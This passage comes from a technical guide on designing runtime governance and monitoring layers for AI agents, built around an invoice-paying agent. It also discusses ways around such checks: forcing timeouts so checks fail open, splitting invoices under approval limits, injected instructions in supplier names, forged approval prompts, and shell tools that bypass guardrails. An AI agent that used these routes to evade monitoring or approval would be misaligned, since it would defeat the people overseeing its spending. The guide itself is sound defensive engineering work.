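| `throw` (the default) | The whole run of the agent fails, so it pays no further invoices |
| `deny` | Strands logs the error and blocks this payment, and the agent continues |
| `proceed` | Strands logs the error and continues as if the check had passed |

An auditor therefore has to look up the setting of every check rather than ask whether Strands as a whole fails closed. The settings apply only when a check throws an error. A check that waits indefinitely for a database never throws one, and a check that catches its own error and returns "proceed" fails open whatever its setting.

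According to Microsoft, ACS fails closed when there is a failure in the policy, the evidence or the processing of the verdict. In the invoice example, the policy might crash, a fraud classifier might not respond, or the policy might return a word that is not an ACS verdict. Microsoft does not specify in its announcement how long ACS waits for slow evidence, so a company should test that. The host also has to treat no response as a denial, because a crashed component cannot return "deny".

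ACGP addresses a subtler problem, which is that a broken evaluator can look like a badly behaved agent. The protocol computes a quality score from five dimensions, such as reasoning and the use of reliable sources, each with a weight, and derives a risk score:

`quality = sum of (score × weight)`

`risk = 1 − quality`

It requires each dimension to carry a status, so that an evaluation failure does not pass for an ordinary low score.

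| What happened | Status | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer failed and had no fallback | `error` | Counts as 0.0 |
| The scorer failed and used a declared fallback | `degraded` | Uses the fallback score |
| An optional check of sources was unavailable | `unavailable` | Other scorers may take over its weight |
| The agent's evidence did not meet the policy | `failed_evidence_policy` | Counts as 0.0, and the scorer does not run |

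This distinguishes the two cases in the record, but the arithmetic treats them the same. In ACGP's worked example, the five dimensions give a quality of 0.854 and a risk of 0.146. The source dimension contributes 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.160, to quality. If its scorer fails with an `error`, quality falls to 0.694 and risk rises to 0.306. At ACGP's GT-2 level of oversight, where the default risk limit for "ok" is 0.25, the result changes from "ok" to "nudge" although the agent has done nothing different.

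Sharing out the missing weight among the other four dimensions has the opposite effect. Quality becomes 0.694 ÷ 0.80, or 0.8675, and risk falls to 0.1325, so the action looks slightly safer than it did when the source check was working. An auditor should read the status next to every score and find out which of these methods the policy uses.

### ACGP's fail-closed tripwires

ACGP's *Tripwires & Safety Semantics* (2026) calls fail-closed behaviour "non-negotiable". If a timeout, an internal error, a missing field or a value of the wrong type prevents the layer from evaluating a tripwire, the layer must apply the response the tripwire's author configured for a violation. The default time limit is 100 milliseconds for a check in memory and 300 milliseconds for one that looks up stored data.

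Whether this stops the action depends on the configured response, which can be "nudge", "escalate", "block" or "halt". Suppose the daily limit is a tripwire that needs the total of the day's payments, and the database takes 400 milliseconds to return it. If the configured response is "block", the layer stops the payment. If it is "nudge", the layer advises the agent, and the payment may still go ahead. In advisory mode, which is ACGP's default, even "block" only produces a report.

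ACGP's rule is therefore better described as "treat a failed check as a violation". This is stricter than ignoring the failure, and a tripwire set to "block" or "halt" in active mode does fail closed. But the same setting determines the response to both violations and errors. A company might want to end the session if an agent pays a sanctioned supplier, but not each time the sanctions database is 100 milliseconds late. A separate setting for errors would allow this.

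The guarantee also doesn't extend beyond the tripwire. If the agent cannot reach the governance service, ACGP lets a deployment choose between denying the action, allowing and logging it (which is failing open), and using a cached decision. For a spending limit, a cached decision is little better than failing open, because an "ok" from the morning doesn't reflect what the agent has spent since.

### When failing open is the better choice

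Strands Agents recommends `proceed` for checks such as logging, where availability matters more than enforcement. That is reasonable for a debugging log but riskier for an audit log, because the agent could make payments during a logging outage and leave no record of them.

There is a stronger case for failing open where stopping the action is itself harmful. An agent that warns a bank about a suspected fraud should probably still send the warning if the check on its wording is down. With no information about the particular action, failing open costs less on average when:

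`p × A < (1 − p) × B`

- `p` is the probability that the action breaks the rule.
- `A` is the cost of allowing an action that breaks it.
- `B` is the cost of stopping an action that does not.

Suppose 1% of large invoices are fraudulent, paying a fraudulent one costs the company $12,400, and paying a legitimate one late costs $50. Failing open then costs an average of $124 per invoice and failing closed costs $49.50, so the payment check should fail closed. A badly worded fraud warning might cost $20 and a missing one $5,000. Even if half the warnings were badly worded, failing open would be far cheaper for the check on those warnings.

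This calculation assumes that outages happen by chance. An attacker who can make a check time out, perhaps with an enormous invoice, can choose when it fails, and `p` is then close to 1. Failing closed lets the same attacker stop every payment, which is usually the smaller loss for an accounts department but might not be for a hospital.

A company can also choose a response between the two. During an outage, it could let the agent pay invoices under $500, up to a small fixed total, and send the rest to a person. Sending invoices to a person only works if someone is available, so the specification also needs a rule for unanswered approval requests.

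## Specifying what each intervention does

The host has to act on the governance layer's verdict. A word like "deny" can mean several things, so a specification has to define each intervention by its effects. There are some effects that no monitor can produce.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and end the program when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens. A safety property meets three conditions:

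- The rule judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

The $50,000 daily limit meets all three. The rule "pay every approved invoice" does not, since the agent can always pay later. In a similar example from Schneider, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can keep the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller can stop. Likewise, ending the accounts-payable agent's session does not get an invoice paid.

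Data leaks fail the first condition because one run cannot show whether an email reveals something about customer records. That depends on whether the email would have been different if the records had been different. According to Schneider, monitors described as preventing leaks actually enforce a stricter rule. One such rule is "send no messages after reading a file", which also stops harmless messages.

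A monitor must also be able to prevent the forbidden step. Schneider points out that no monitor can guarantee access to a resource within a set number of seconds, because it cannot stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined his theory by separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. The layer can control the agent's payment requests, but it can at best observe payments that an employee makes through the bank's website. It can therefore enforce a daily limit on the agent's payments, but not on the company's total payments.

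*Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can do more than stop execution. They can suppress a step, insert a new one, or do both to replace one step with another. The paper gives examples of rules that one kind of monitor can enforce and another cannot. For instance, a layer that can insert steps could pay an approved invoice itself just before the due date. But it would then need its own power to spend money, so most companies would probably prefer it to alert a person.

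### Soundness and transparency

Soundness and transparency are two standards for judging an enforcement method. A monitor is sound if every sequence of actions it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves every sequence that already obeys the rule. A monitor that blocks all payments is sound for the daily limit but not transparent, while one that only writes reports is transparent but not sound.

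Suppose the agent has paid out $41,000 and plans three steps. It will pay the $12,400 invoice, email that supplier to confirm the payment, and pay a different supplier $3,000. In the table, only the daily limit applies, and the model does not learn of any intervention.

| Planned step | Stopping | Suppressing | Replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the $12,400 invoice | The host blocks it and ends the session | The host skips it | The host schedules it for tomorrow |
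| Email the supplier: "We have paid your invoice" | Does not happen | Goes out, but is false | Goes out, but is false |
| Pay the other supplier $3,000 | Does not happen | Goes through | Goes through |
| Total for the day | $41,000 | $44,000 | $44,000 |

All three methods are sound here because the total stays below $50,000. Stopping leaves a permitted $3,000 payment undone, while suppressing and replacing send a supplier false information. Transparency doesn't help choose between them because it protects only sequences that obey the rule throughout, and this one doesn't, so the company has to decide what should happen to the remaining steps.

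For an agent, replacing a step with an acceptable one is very different from ending the program, because the model plans its next steps from its information about what has already happened. Schneider saw no material difference between the two, which is reasonable when the only question is which rules a monitor can enforce.

### The published vocabularies

The table below groups the words four systems use for interventions by what happens to the action. For ACGP, it assumes active mode, in which the software carries out its decisions. A dash means the system has no separate word for the intervention.

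| What happens | ACS | AARM | ACGP | Strands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action runs | `allow` | `ALLOW` | `ok` | `proceed` |
| It runs with a warning or a mark for review | `warn` | – | `ok` plus `flag` | – |
| It runs in a changed form | `transform`, or redaction effects in the announced edition | `MODIFY` | `nudge` with modifications | `transform` |
| The agent gets advice and tries again | – | – | `nudge`, in some settings | `guide` |
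| It waits for a person | `escalate` | `STEP_UP` | `escalate` | `confirm` |
| It waits for more information | – | `DEFER` | – | – |
| It does not run | `deny` | `DENY` | `block` | `deny` |
| The session ends | – | – | `halt` | – |

Two words in the same row can still require different behaviour. Microsoft lets the host respond to `warn` by "recording or surfacing a warning", so an unread log entry is enough. ACGP's `flag` also adds to the agent's "trust debt", a running record of past interventions that can lead to closer scrutiny. A flag can accompany any of the five main decisions but must not stop an action by itself.

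An intervention's effect can also depend on the interception point. In Strands, "deny" cancels whatever is about to happen, such as a single payment if it is used before a tool call, or the whole task if it is used before the agent starts. "Transform" can change the amount of a payment before it is made, but afterwards it can change only what the model reads about the payment. A specification should therefore define an intervention separately for each point where a rule may use it.

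### Five questions to answer

A complete definition of an intervention specifies whether the action runs, whether the session continues, what the model receives, whether the agent may retry, and who can lift the intervention. The accounts department could define its interventions as follows.

| Intervention | Does the action run? | Does the session continue? | What does the model receive? | May the agent retry? | Who can lift it? |
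|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Yes | Yes | The bank's confirmation | No, to avoid paying twice | Nobody needs to |
| Warn | Yes | Yes | The confirmation, while the finance team gets the warning | No, to avoid paying twice | Nobody needs to |
| Change | Yes, in its new form | Yes | The result and a description of the change | Not in the original form | The owner of the rule |
| Advise | No | Yes | What to correct | Yes, twice | Nobody, but a corrected request can pass |
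| Hold for approval | Only after approval | Yes, for other invoices | Notice that the payment is waiting | Not while the request is open | A named approver |
| Defer | Only after the missing facts arrive and the rules pass | Yes, for other invoices | Notice of what is missing | Not while the payment is waiting | The layer, once it has the facts |
| Deny | No | Yes | The reason, and notice that the refusal covers the whole invoice | Not today | The finance director, for this invoice only |
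| Halt | No | No | Nothing | No | An administrator, who restarts the agent |

The published systems address only some of these questions. Errico requires a denied action to have no effects, but AARM's requirements for its five decisions do not cover what the model is told or whether the agent may retry. Two products could both meet these requirements even if one allows no retries after a denial and the other allows a hundred.

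A person who lifts an intervention can either allow one action or change the rule. If the finance director raises the daily limit to $54,000 to let the $12,400 invoice through, the agent can spend the remaining $600 on anything, whereas an exception for that invoice alone would leave nothing extra to spend. Restarting a halted agent needs similar care, because if the restart also resets the day's running total to zero, it would let the agent exceed the daily limit without anyone deciding to allow it.

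### What the model is told

After a denial, the agent keeps running, and the denial message becomes part of the input the model uses to choose its next step.

Suppose the approval rule denies the $12,400 payment. If the message is just "denied", it doesn't distinguish a forbidden payment from a temporary fault, so the model may request the same payment again. If the message is "payments above $10,000 need approval", it discloses the limit, and the model might split the invoice to stay under it. A better message would name the permitted next steps: "This invoice needs a manager's approval, however you divide it. Request approval or move on to the next invoice." The layer still needs its rule against split invoices, because the message doesn't enforce anything.

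An informative refusal message helps an agent that is following an attacker's instructions as well as one that is trying to comply. A company can reduce this risk by naming the next step without stating the exact limit. It should also write the message in advance instead of copying text from the invoice into it, because a supplier's name could contain an instruction, which would then reach the model as part of an official refusal.

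The systems differ in who decides what message the model receives. In Strands, the check supplies a reason and the model receives it. An ACS verdict can include a short reason code and a message, but Microsoft describes the message as "host facing text". The host may pass it on, rewrite it or leave it out, so the same ACS policy can lead to different behaviour in two agents. A company that moves a policy between hosts should test the message the model receives as well as the verdict.

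Schneider also considered notifying a program of a violation instead of stopping the program, so that it could substitute another step. He concluded that a monitor that must always notify can enforce fewer rules than one that may also stop the program. The same limit applies to any layer that can only return advice, because such a layer can do nothing more if the agent keeps proposing forbidden steps.

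### Retries

If a Strands check returns "guide" after a model response, the toolkit calls the model again. Strands Agents states that the toolkit does not limit these retries and that each check must ensure they end.

In one example from the toolkit's documentation, a check called `ToneSteering` returns the advice "Use a more professional tone" after every model response, whatever the response contains. If a developer copied it unchanged, the agent would keep rewriting its answer and never finish. The example's limit of ten tool calls would not stop this, because rewriting an answer uses no tools.

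Strands Agents suggests that a check count its retries and switch to "deny" after repeated failures. But "deny" does not work after a model response, so a developer who counts retries there would have to issue the denial at another point, such as before the next model call.

A simple calculation helps in choosing a limit:

`chance that every attempt fails = (1 − p)^n`

Here `p` is the chance that one attempt satisfies the rule and `n` is the number of attempts. If `p` is 0.6, three attempts all fail 6.4% of the time, so a fourth adds little. The formula is optimistic because it assumes that attempts are independent, and a model that misunderstood the advice once may well misunderstand it again. If the model lacks a fact it needs, such as the supplier's tax number, `p` is zero and retrying will not help.

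The specification must also define what counts as a retry. If the layer counts only identical requests, an agent can reset the count by changing the amount by one cent. Counting all attempts to pay the same invoice prevents this, if the payment request identifies the invoice. After the last allowed attempt, the layer can deny the payment for the day or send it to a person.

### Holding an action

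A held action has not run, but the layer may still release it. In the terms of *Edit automata*, the monitor suppresses the step now and inserts it later. AARM holds actions in two ways. `STEP_UP` waits for a person's approval, and `DEFER` waits for missing or clearer information.

Errico requires deferral in three situations:

- A rule refers to a fact that the session does not yet contain.
- Rules with the same priority produce conflicting decisions.
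- The system uses a confidence score, and the score falls below the company's chosen minimum.

Waiting makes sense when a missing fact may arrive, but it is less useful when two rules conflict. If the approval rule requires a person's approval for the $12,400 payment, the daily limit requires a denial, and both rules have the same priority, AARM would defer the payment. More information about the invoice would not resolve the conflict. Unless somebody intervened, the deferral would time out and AARM would, by default, deny the payment.

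While an action waits, AARM also defers any later action that needs its output. Other actions should proceed. Checking only for needed outputs can miss that two payments share a budget. Suppose the layer defers an $8,500 payment because the supplier's record is missing. With $41,000 already paid, this payment would bring the total to $49,500, which is within the limit. Meanwhile, the agent pays another supplier $6,000, which goes ahead because it doesn't need the deferred payment's output. If the layer then releases the $8,500 based on its earlier calculation, the total reaches $55,500, which is over the limit. A layer should therefore evaluate a held action again just before releasing it.

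AARM also requires a configurable limit on how many actions a session can have deferred at once. Above that limit, the system must "deny subsequent actions", which could mean every later action or only those it would otherwise have deferred. A specification should state which, because if the system denies every later action, a few invoices with missing records could stop the agent from even reading the next invoice.

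### Changing an action

Redacting a number from an email usually leaves its purpose intact, but changing a payment is riskier. If $41,000 has already been paid that day, a layer could reduce the $12,400 payment to $9,000 to stay within the $50,000 daily limit. The reduced payment would also fall below the $10,000 approval limit. The layer would in effect have split the invoice, as a badly behaved agent might, and the supplier would still be owed $3,400.

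The layer should check a changed action against every rule again, and its approval rule should use the full invoice amount. The layer should also tell the model what changed, or the agent may record the invoice as fully paid.

An auditor may find it hard to reconstruct the change because the default ACS logs omit both the tool arguments and the new value. A company that lets its layer alter payments would need to store the original and new amounts elsewhere.

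### Advisory and enforcing mode

In enforcing mode, the host or layer carries out the interventions that advisory mode only reports. ACGP calls enforcing mode "active" and advisory mode "passive". Passive is the default, so enforcement is off if the setting is left out. The mode can also change during a session. ACGP requires the audit record to include any change from active to passive and the reason for it, and an auditor should check for such changes before assuming that a logged "block" was enforced.

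In ACGP, the term "nudge" covers several behaviors. A nudge suggests that the agent modify its action, and the agent has to acknowledge it. What happens next depends on the mode, on whether the nudge includes specific modifications, and on two settings. One setting determines whether the agent should proceed or retry after acknowledging the nudge. The other determines whether the software may apply the modifications itself, without a new request from the agent.

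| Mode | Nudge includes modifications? | After acknowledgement | Software may apply them itself? | What happens to the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Either | Either setting | Either | The agent may proceed unchanged or retry |
| Active | No | Proceed | Makes no difference | It continues unchanged |
| Active | No | Retry | Makes no difference | The agent must submit it again |
| Active | Yes | Proceed | No | The software blocks it |
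| Active | Yes | Proceed | Yes | It continues with the modifications, or the software blocks it if it cannot apply them safely |
| Active | Yes | Retry | No | The agent must submit it again with the modifications |
| Active | Yes | Retry | Yes | It continues with the modifications, or the agent must submit it again |

Suppose the layer nudges the agent about the $12,400 payment. In passive mode, the agent can acknowledge the nudge and pay anyway. In active mode with the "proceed" setting, a nudge without modifications also lets the payment through. But if the policy's author adds a modification, such as changing the date to tomorrow, and the software isn't allowed to apply it, the nudge blocks the payment. This follows from ACGP's rule that an action must not continue without the modifications, but an author who only wanted to make the advice clearer might not expect it.

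Acknowledgement is weak evidence of compliance. It shows that the agent received the nudge, but the agent can still do what it was warned against.

Advisory mode is still useful for testing a new rule before it can stop any real payments. Its results need careful reading, though, because enforcement would have changed what happened next. Suppose the agent pays the $12,400 invoice in advisory mode, bringing the total to $53,400, and then pays ten invoices of $500. The layer reports eleven violations of the daily limit. In enforcing mode, it would have blocked only the first payment, because the ten small ones would then have brought the total to just $46,000.

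The error can also go the other way. In advisory mode, the agent has no reason to try to get around a denial, so the trial does not measure how often the agent would split an invoice or repeat a request. A company could run a second trial in enforcing mode with a simulated bank, so that denials affect the agent but no money moves.

### Actions that have already happened

No intervention can prevent an action that has already taken effect. Errico separates a tool's output, such as the bank's confirmation, from its effect, which is the movement of money. He lists three kinds of effect:

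- **Reversible:** The company can undo the effect, as when it recovers a deleted record.
- **Irreversible:** The company cannot undo it. His examples include a sent email and a financial transfer.
- **Cascading:** The effect triggers others in connected systems. A payment might cause the supplier's software to ship goods, for instance.

Rollback reverses an effect by restoring an earlier state. If the agent marks the wrong invoice as paid, the host can restore the old entry from a saved copy. A bank transfer requires compensation, a new action that offsets the original one, such as asking the supplier for a refund. If an effect cascades, undoing the first step leaves the later ones in place. For example, the supplier may return the money after the goods have already left the warehouse.

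Halting an agent can leave work that needs repair, even when each completed step was correct. Suppose the agent pays a $6,000 invoice and the layer halts the session before the agent marks the invoice as paid. Another agent or an employee may then see it listed as unpaid and pay it again. A definition of "halt" should therefore state who finishes or reverses incomplete work. The halted agent cannot do it, and probably should not if it was halted for suspicious behaviour.

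The company should choose a remedy for each tool before the agent first uses it. The specification can name the reversing action, the person or program that carries it out and the time available. The host also has to save whatever the remedy will need, such as the old ledger entry or the bank's transaction number. If several steps need reversing, the usual order is last to first, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

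Compensation is also an action that needs a verdict. For example, a refund request sent to an address from a fraudulent invoice would go to the attacker. The specification should also state whether a refund lowers the day's total. If the company recovers the $12,400 and subtracts it from $53,400, the total returns to $41,000 and the agent may spend another $9,000 that day. It is safer to count all outgoing payments, even if they are later refunded.

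A rule that requires mistakes to be corrected is also harder to enforce than one that prohibits them. The rule "recover every overpayment within seven days" permits a violation of the daily limit as long as a correction follows. Ending the session after an overpayment would leave the money with the supplier, just as stopping Schneider's seller leaves the customer without the service. The layer can ensure that somebody requests a refund, but it can't make the supplier pay and can only record whether the money arrives.

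## Specifying how a human approves an action

The house rule "payments above $10,000 need human approval" leaves several things unspecified, so two companies could both enforce it on the $12,400 invoice and get very different results.

| What the rule leaves open | Loose version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Who may approve | Anyone who can open the approval screen | A finance manager who did not enter the invoice |
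| What they see | "Allow payment?" | The amount, the account number and where the agent found it |
| What the approval covers | Any payment to this supplier | One payment of $12,400 to this account for this invoice |
| How long it lasts | Until the session ends | Until 5 p.m., or until one of those facts changes |
| What happens if nobody answers | The payment goes ahead | The request passes to a second manager while the payment waits |

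In the examples below, the company has moved the payment to the next morning. The agent has paid nothing yet that day, so the daily limit allows the payment and only the approval rule applies.

### Who approves and what the approval covers

Someone with access to the approval screen may not have the authority to approve a payment. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance application that needs a senior underwriter's approval because of its value. A junior underwriter approves it, and a check that looks only for a recorded approval would accept this. The layer has to compare the approver's role with the rule for that case.

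A well-chosen approver can still make a bad decision. Errico classes human approvers as "partially trusted", because AARM can send them a request but cannot keep an attacker from deceiving or pressuring them. He also cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts or displayed one action while a different one ran.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recommend tying an approval to the exact tool, content and recipient. The approval screen should take these from the layer's own records, not the agent's description, and the layer should check again if they change. The invoice approval should also work only once, so that the agent can't use it to pay twice.

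Approving a whole class of actions saves time, but the class can be much broader than it looks. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users write rules that approve certain commands in advance. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026. It reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data.

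Clicking "always allow" therefore changes the rules rather than approving an action. ACGP treats changes that weaken its policies more strictly than single decisions. At its three highest levels of oversight, such changes need approval from two of three approvers and a delay of at least an hour. A company could apply the same requirements to standing approvals for its payment tool.

An approver may also want to approve an action with conditions. An individual draft hosted by the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, includes an answer called `APPROVE_WITH_CONSTRAINTS`. A manager might use it to approve the invoice only if the payment goes out today. The layer can enforce that condition, but it cannot enforce a typed comment such as "fine if the bank details are right" unless somebody turns the comment into a rule.

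### Waiting for a person or for information

For the $12,400 payment, all the facts are available to the layer and only a manager's authority is missing, so under AARM the layer should use `STEP_UP`. If the supplier's record has not loaded, the layer should use `DEFER`, because a manager would have to guess without the record, and the rules may be able to decide the case once it loads.

In Errico's example of a deferral, an agent starts replacing login credentials outside the usual maintenance period. The user's request is ambiguous, and nothing earlier in the session shows whether the change is legitimate. A maintenance ticket might settle the question without human review.

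But Errico also lets human oversight resolve a deferral, so the two decisions can end the same way. The record should show what ended the wait. The meaning of "deferred" also varies. In the IETF draft, `DEFER` is one of the answers a person can give, so "deferred" could mean that nobody has looked at the payment, or that a manager has looked and postponed the decision.

### When nobody answers

A specification needs both a timeout, which limits how long a request waits for an answer, and an expiry, which limits how long an answer remains valid.

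AWS (Amazon Web Services) lists three responses to a timeout in its workflow service, Step Functions: notify a second reviewer, escalate to management, or use a safe fallback, which usually means blocking the action. ESCALATE.md (2026), a minor convention for writing approval rules in a text file, stops the agent completely by default and offers denying the request as an alternative. Denial is probably better for the accounts department, because stopping the agent would hold up payments to every supplier whenever one manager didn't respond in time. Silence should not count as approval of a payment, because an attacker could then get a false invoice paid by sending it when the office is empty.

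The specification should also cover late answers. If the request times out at noon and the manager clicks "approve" at 12:05, the layer should reject the answer and require a new request. Otherwise, the payment could go out after the agent has recorded it as denied.

A request can also disappear while it waits. In active mode, ACGP requires a pending escalation to survive a software restart, and the system must fail closed if it cannot save the request safely. Suppose the server restarts at 9:50 while a manager is reading the request. If the request existed only in memory, her approval at 10:00 would match nothing, and the agent might already have sent a second request to another manager. Saving the request avoids this, but each invoice also needs a single identifier so that two approvals cannot produce two payments.

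In passive mode, ACGP has no such requirement, and the agent can pay while the manager is still deciding.

### When the facts change after approval

At 10:00, a manager approves a $12,400 payment to a supplier. At 10:20, someone changes the supplier's bank details in the company's register, and the payment goes out at 10:30.

Where the money goes depends on what the payment tool takes as input. If it takes an account number, the money goes to the old account, which the supplier may have closed. If it takes a supplier number and looks up the account at 10:30, the money goes to an account the manager never saw. The tool's arguments still match the approval exactly, so tying the approval to them does not catch the change.

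Bhadane and colleagues address this problem by separating an approval from an allowance. An approval is a recorded decision by a person or an authorised agent. An allowance is the governance layer's permission to carry out the action, and it lasts only while the facts behind the decision stay the same. Their method has four steps:

1. The layer evaluates the payment and records every fact it used, such as the amount, the account number, the manager's authority and the version of the policy. This record is called the decision read set.
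2. The layer adds later events to a log without changing earlier entries. An event that changes a fact in the read set cancels the allowance.
3. Just before the payment, the program that holds the bank credentials asks the layer whether the allowance is still valid.
4. If it is not, that program holds the payment and the layer evaluates it again.

In the example, the change at 10:20 cancels the allowance. The payment stops at 10:30, and the company's rules can require the manager to approve the new account. A change to the supplier's phone number would not cancel the allowance if the decision did not use the number. If someone restored the old bank details at 10:25, the allowance would still be invalid, because the log would still contain the change. The layer also has to keep new events out of the log between the last check and the payment, or the details could change in that gap.

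The protection fails if the register reports the change at 10:35, after the payment has gone. It also fails if the designers left the account number out of the read set, or if the agent can reach the bank by another route.

Bhadane and colleagues tested the method on 42 hand-written sequences of events, 27 of which contained failures. They used scripts in place of a live agent. For comparison, they ran the same sequences through a system that evaluated each action only once.

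| Result | Evaluated once | Re-checked before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated approvals detected | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Actions that should not have taken effect but did | 15 of 23 | 1 of 23 |
| Proposed actions sent to a person | 5 of 43 | 14 of 43 |

The re-checking system held 14 of the 15 affected actions. In the remaining case, the facts changed after the system had sent the action but before the action finished, so the system could only compensate for the effect.

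The method could easily do better in this comparison, because a system that never checks again cannot detect a later change. The authors also wrote both the rules and the cases. Two of the four have addresses at RunCtrl, so they may have a commercial interest in the design. The authors acknowledge that an ordinary policy check just before the action could detect many of the same changes. For example, an ACS policy at `pre_tool_call` could compare the approved account number with the current one, if the host put both in the snapshot. The test shows that the method works as intended, but not that a company needs it instead of this simpler check.

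Cancelling an approval after every change would create needless work. In five further cases with many irrelevant events, a version that reacted to any change made 74 new evaluations and cancelled five allowances unnecessarily, while the version that followed only the listed facts did neither.

The daily total is a difficult case because it changes with every payment. If each change required a new approval, the manager might have to approve the same invoice several times in half an hour. The layer can instead keep her approval and check the new total against the daily limit at 10:30. If the agent had paid $38,000 since 10:00, the invoice would bring the total to $50,400, and the limit would block it even though her approval was still valid.

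### Confirmations without a person

A logged confirmation does not prove that a person approved the action. In Strands Agents, the developer can write the answer to a "confirm" request into the check itself, so the agent never pauses. In its `AutoApprove` example, the prompt is "Allow search?" and the preset answer is "yes".

That is harmless for a search, but the same code in a payment check would approve the $12,400 invoice without showing it to anyone. If the log contains only "confirmation requested" and "approved", an auditor cannot tell this automatic approval from a manager's decision. Pausing does not guarantee that a human approves the action either, because another program could send the answer, and by default the toolkit accepts the value `True`, "y" or "yes".

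The decision record should therefore identify the person who answered, how the layer verified their identity, and when the request appeared and the answer arrived. If the answer arrived two milliseconds after the request appeared, a manager could not have read the invoice before answering. Bhadane and colleagues also store a fingerprint of the displayed information, a short code calculated from its content, so that an auditor can check whether a saved copy matches what the approver saw.

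### How well people review requests

People who receive many approval requests may stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. These rates alone do not show that users review carelessly, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do not approve everything by reflex.

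Anthropic's controlled experiment is stronger evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so combining both reviews would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

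Anthropic published these results when it made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic also does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the experiment, even though a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command.

Poor information also causes mistakes. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but does not show what the script will do. Some reports involved both problems.

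Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the violation.

They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

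| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

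Most of the improvement came from adding information, and it is uncertain whether reorganising that information helped further. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on how several steps were connected, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

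Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that reviewing was their only task and half the requests were unsafe. A manager who sees one fraudulent invoice a year would probably do worse.

### Asking less often and showing more

Kaptein and colleagues argue against relying on human approval alone, because many agents together can produce more requests than people can meaningfully review, and a tired reviewer may approve requests without checking them. The agent may also have broken a rule before it asks, or an attacker may have led it to the request through a series of harmless-looking steps. They propose keeping human approval but having the governance layer first evaluate the agent's path, select the cases that need a person and show the relevant context.

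The evidence for showing context is stronger than the evidence for asking less often. Anthropic's testers did worse as requests accumulated, which suggests that fewer requests would help. But they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking less often is not enough.

Commercial agents often make selective approval difficult. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, finds that these agents tend to offer only constant approval requests or AI guardrails, which users cannot always control. An accounts department can instead use software to check most of its rules without a language model.

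*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a suitable order for these checks, in which deny rules run first, then allow rules, and only the remaining actions go to a person. The sorting depends on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it could do. For example, the accounts department could deny payments to sanctioned suppliers and allow a $300 invoice to an account it has paid for years. A manager would decide on payments above $10,000 and on any payment to a new account. The number of requests the manager receives would depend on where the company sets its thresholds.

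For a new account, the manager can also call the supplier on a number the company already had, which the layer cannot do. The approval screen could require the manager to enter the last four digits of the account number as the supplier reads them out, so that a single click is not enough to approve the payment.

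## Writing tripwires

The $50,000 daily limit suits a tripwire because a payment either takes the total above $50,000 or it doesn't. But two careful programmers could implement "no more than $50,000 a day" differently and reach different answers about whether the agent may pay the $12,400 invoice.

### What "tripwire" means

"Tripwire" has at least two technical meanings. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a tripwire is a flag set by a guardrail, a function that a developer writes to check the user's request or the agent's final answer. The function returns `tripwireTriggered` as true or false, and according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a true value makes the toolkit throw an error and stop the run. By default, the check on the user's request runs alongside the agent to save time, so the agent may already have made a payment when the tripwire fires. Setting `runInParallel`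 to false makes the agent wait for the check.

The toolkit also has guardrails for individual tool calls, which can either reject a call with a message and let the run continue, or trigger a tripwire. The daily limit belongs in one of these guardrails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends placing such a check next to the tool that causes the outside effect, because the check on the user's request runs only for the first agent in a chain. Tool guardrails do not cover the toolkit's built-in shell tool, so an agent that pays through a shell command would bypass them.

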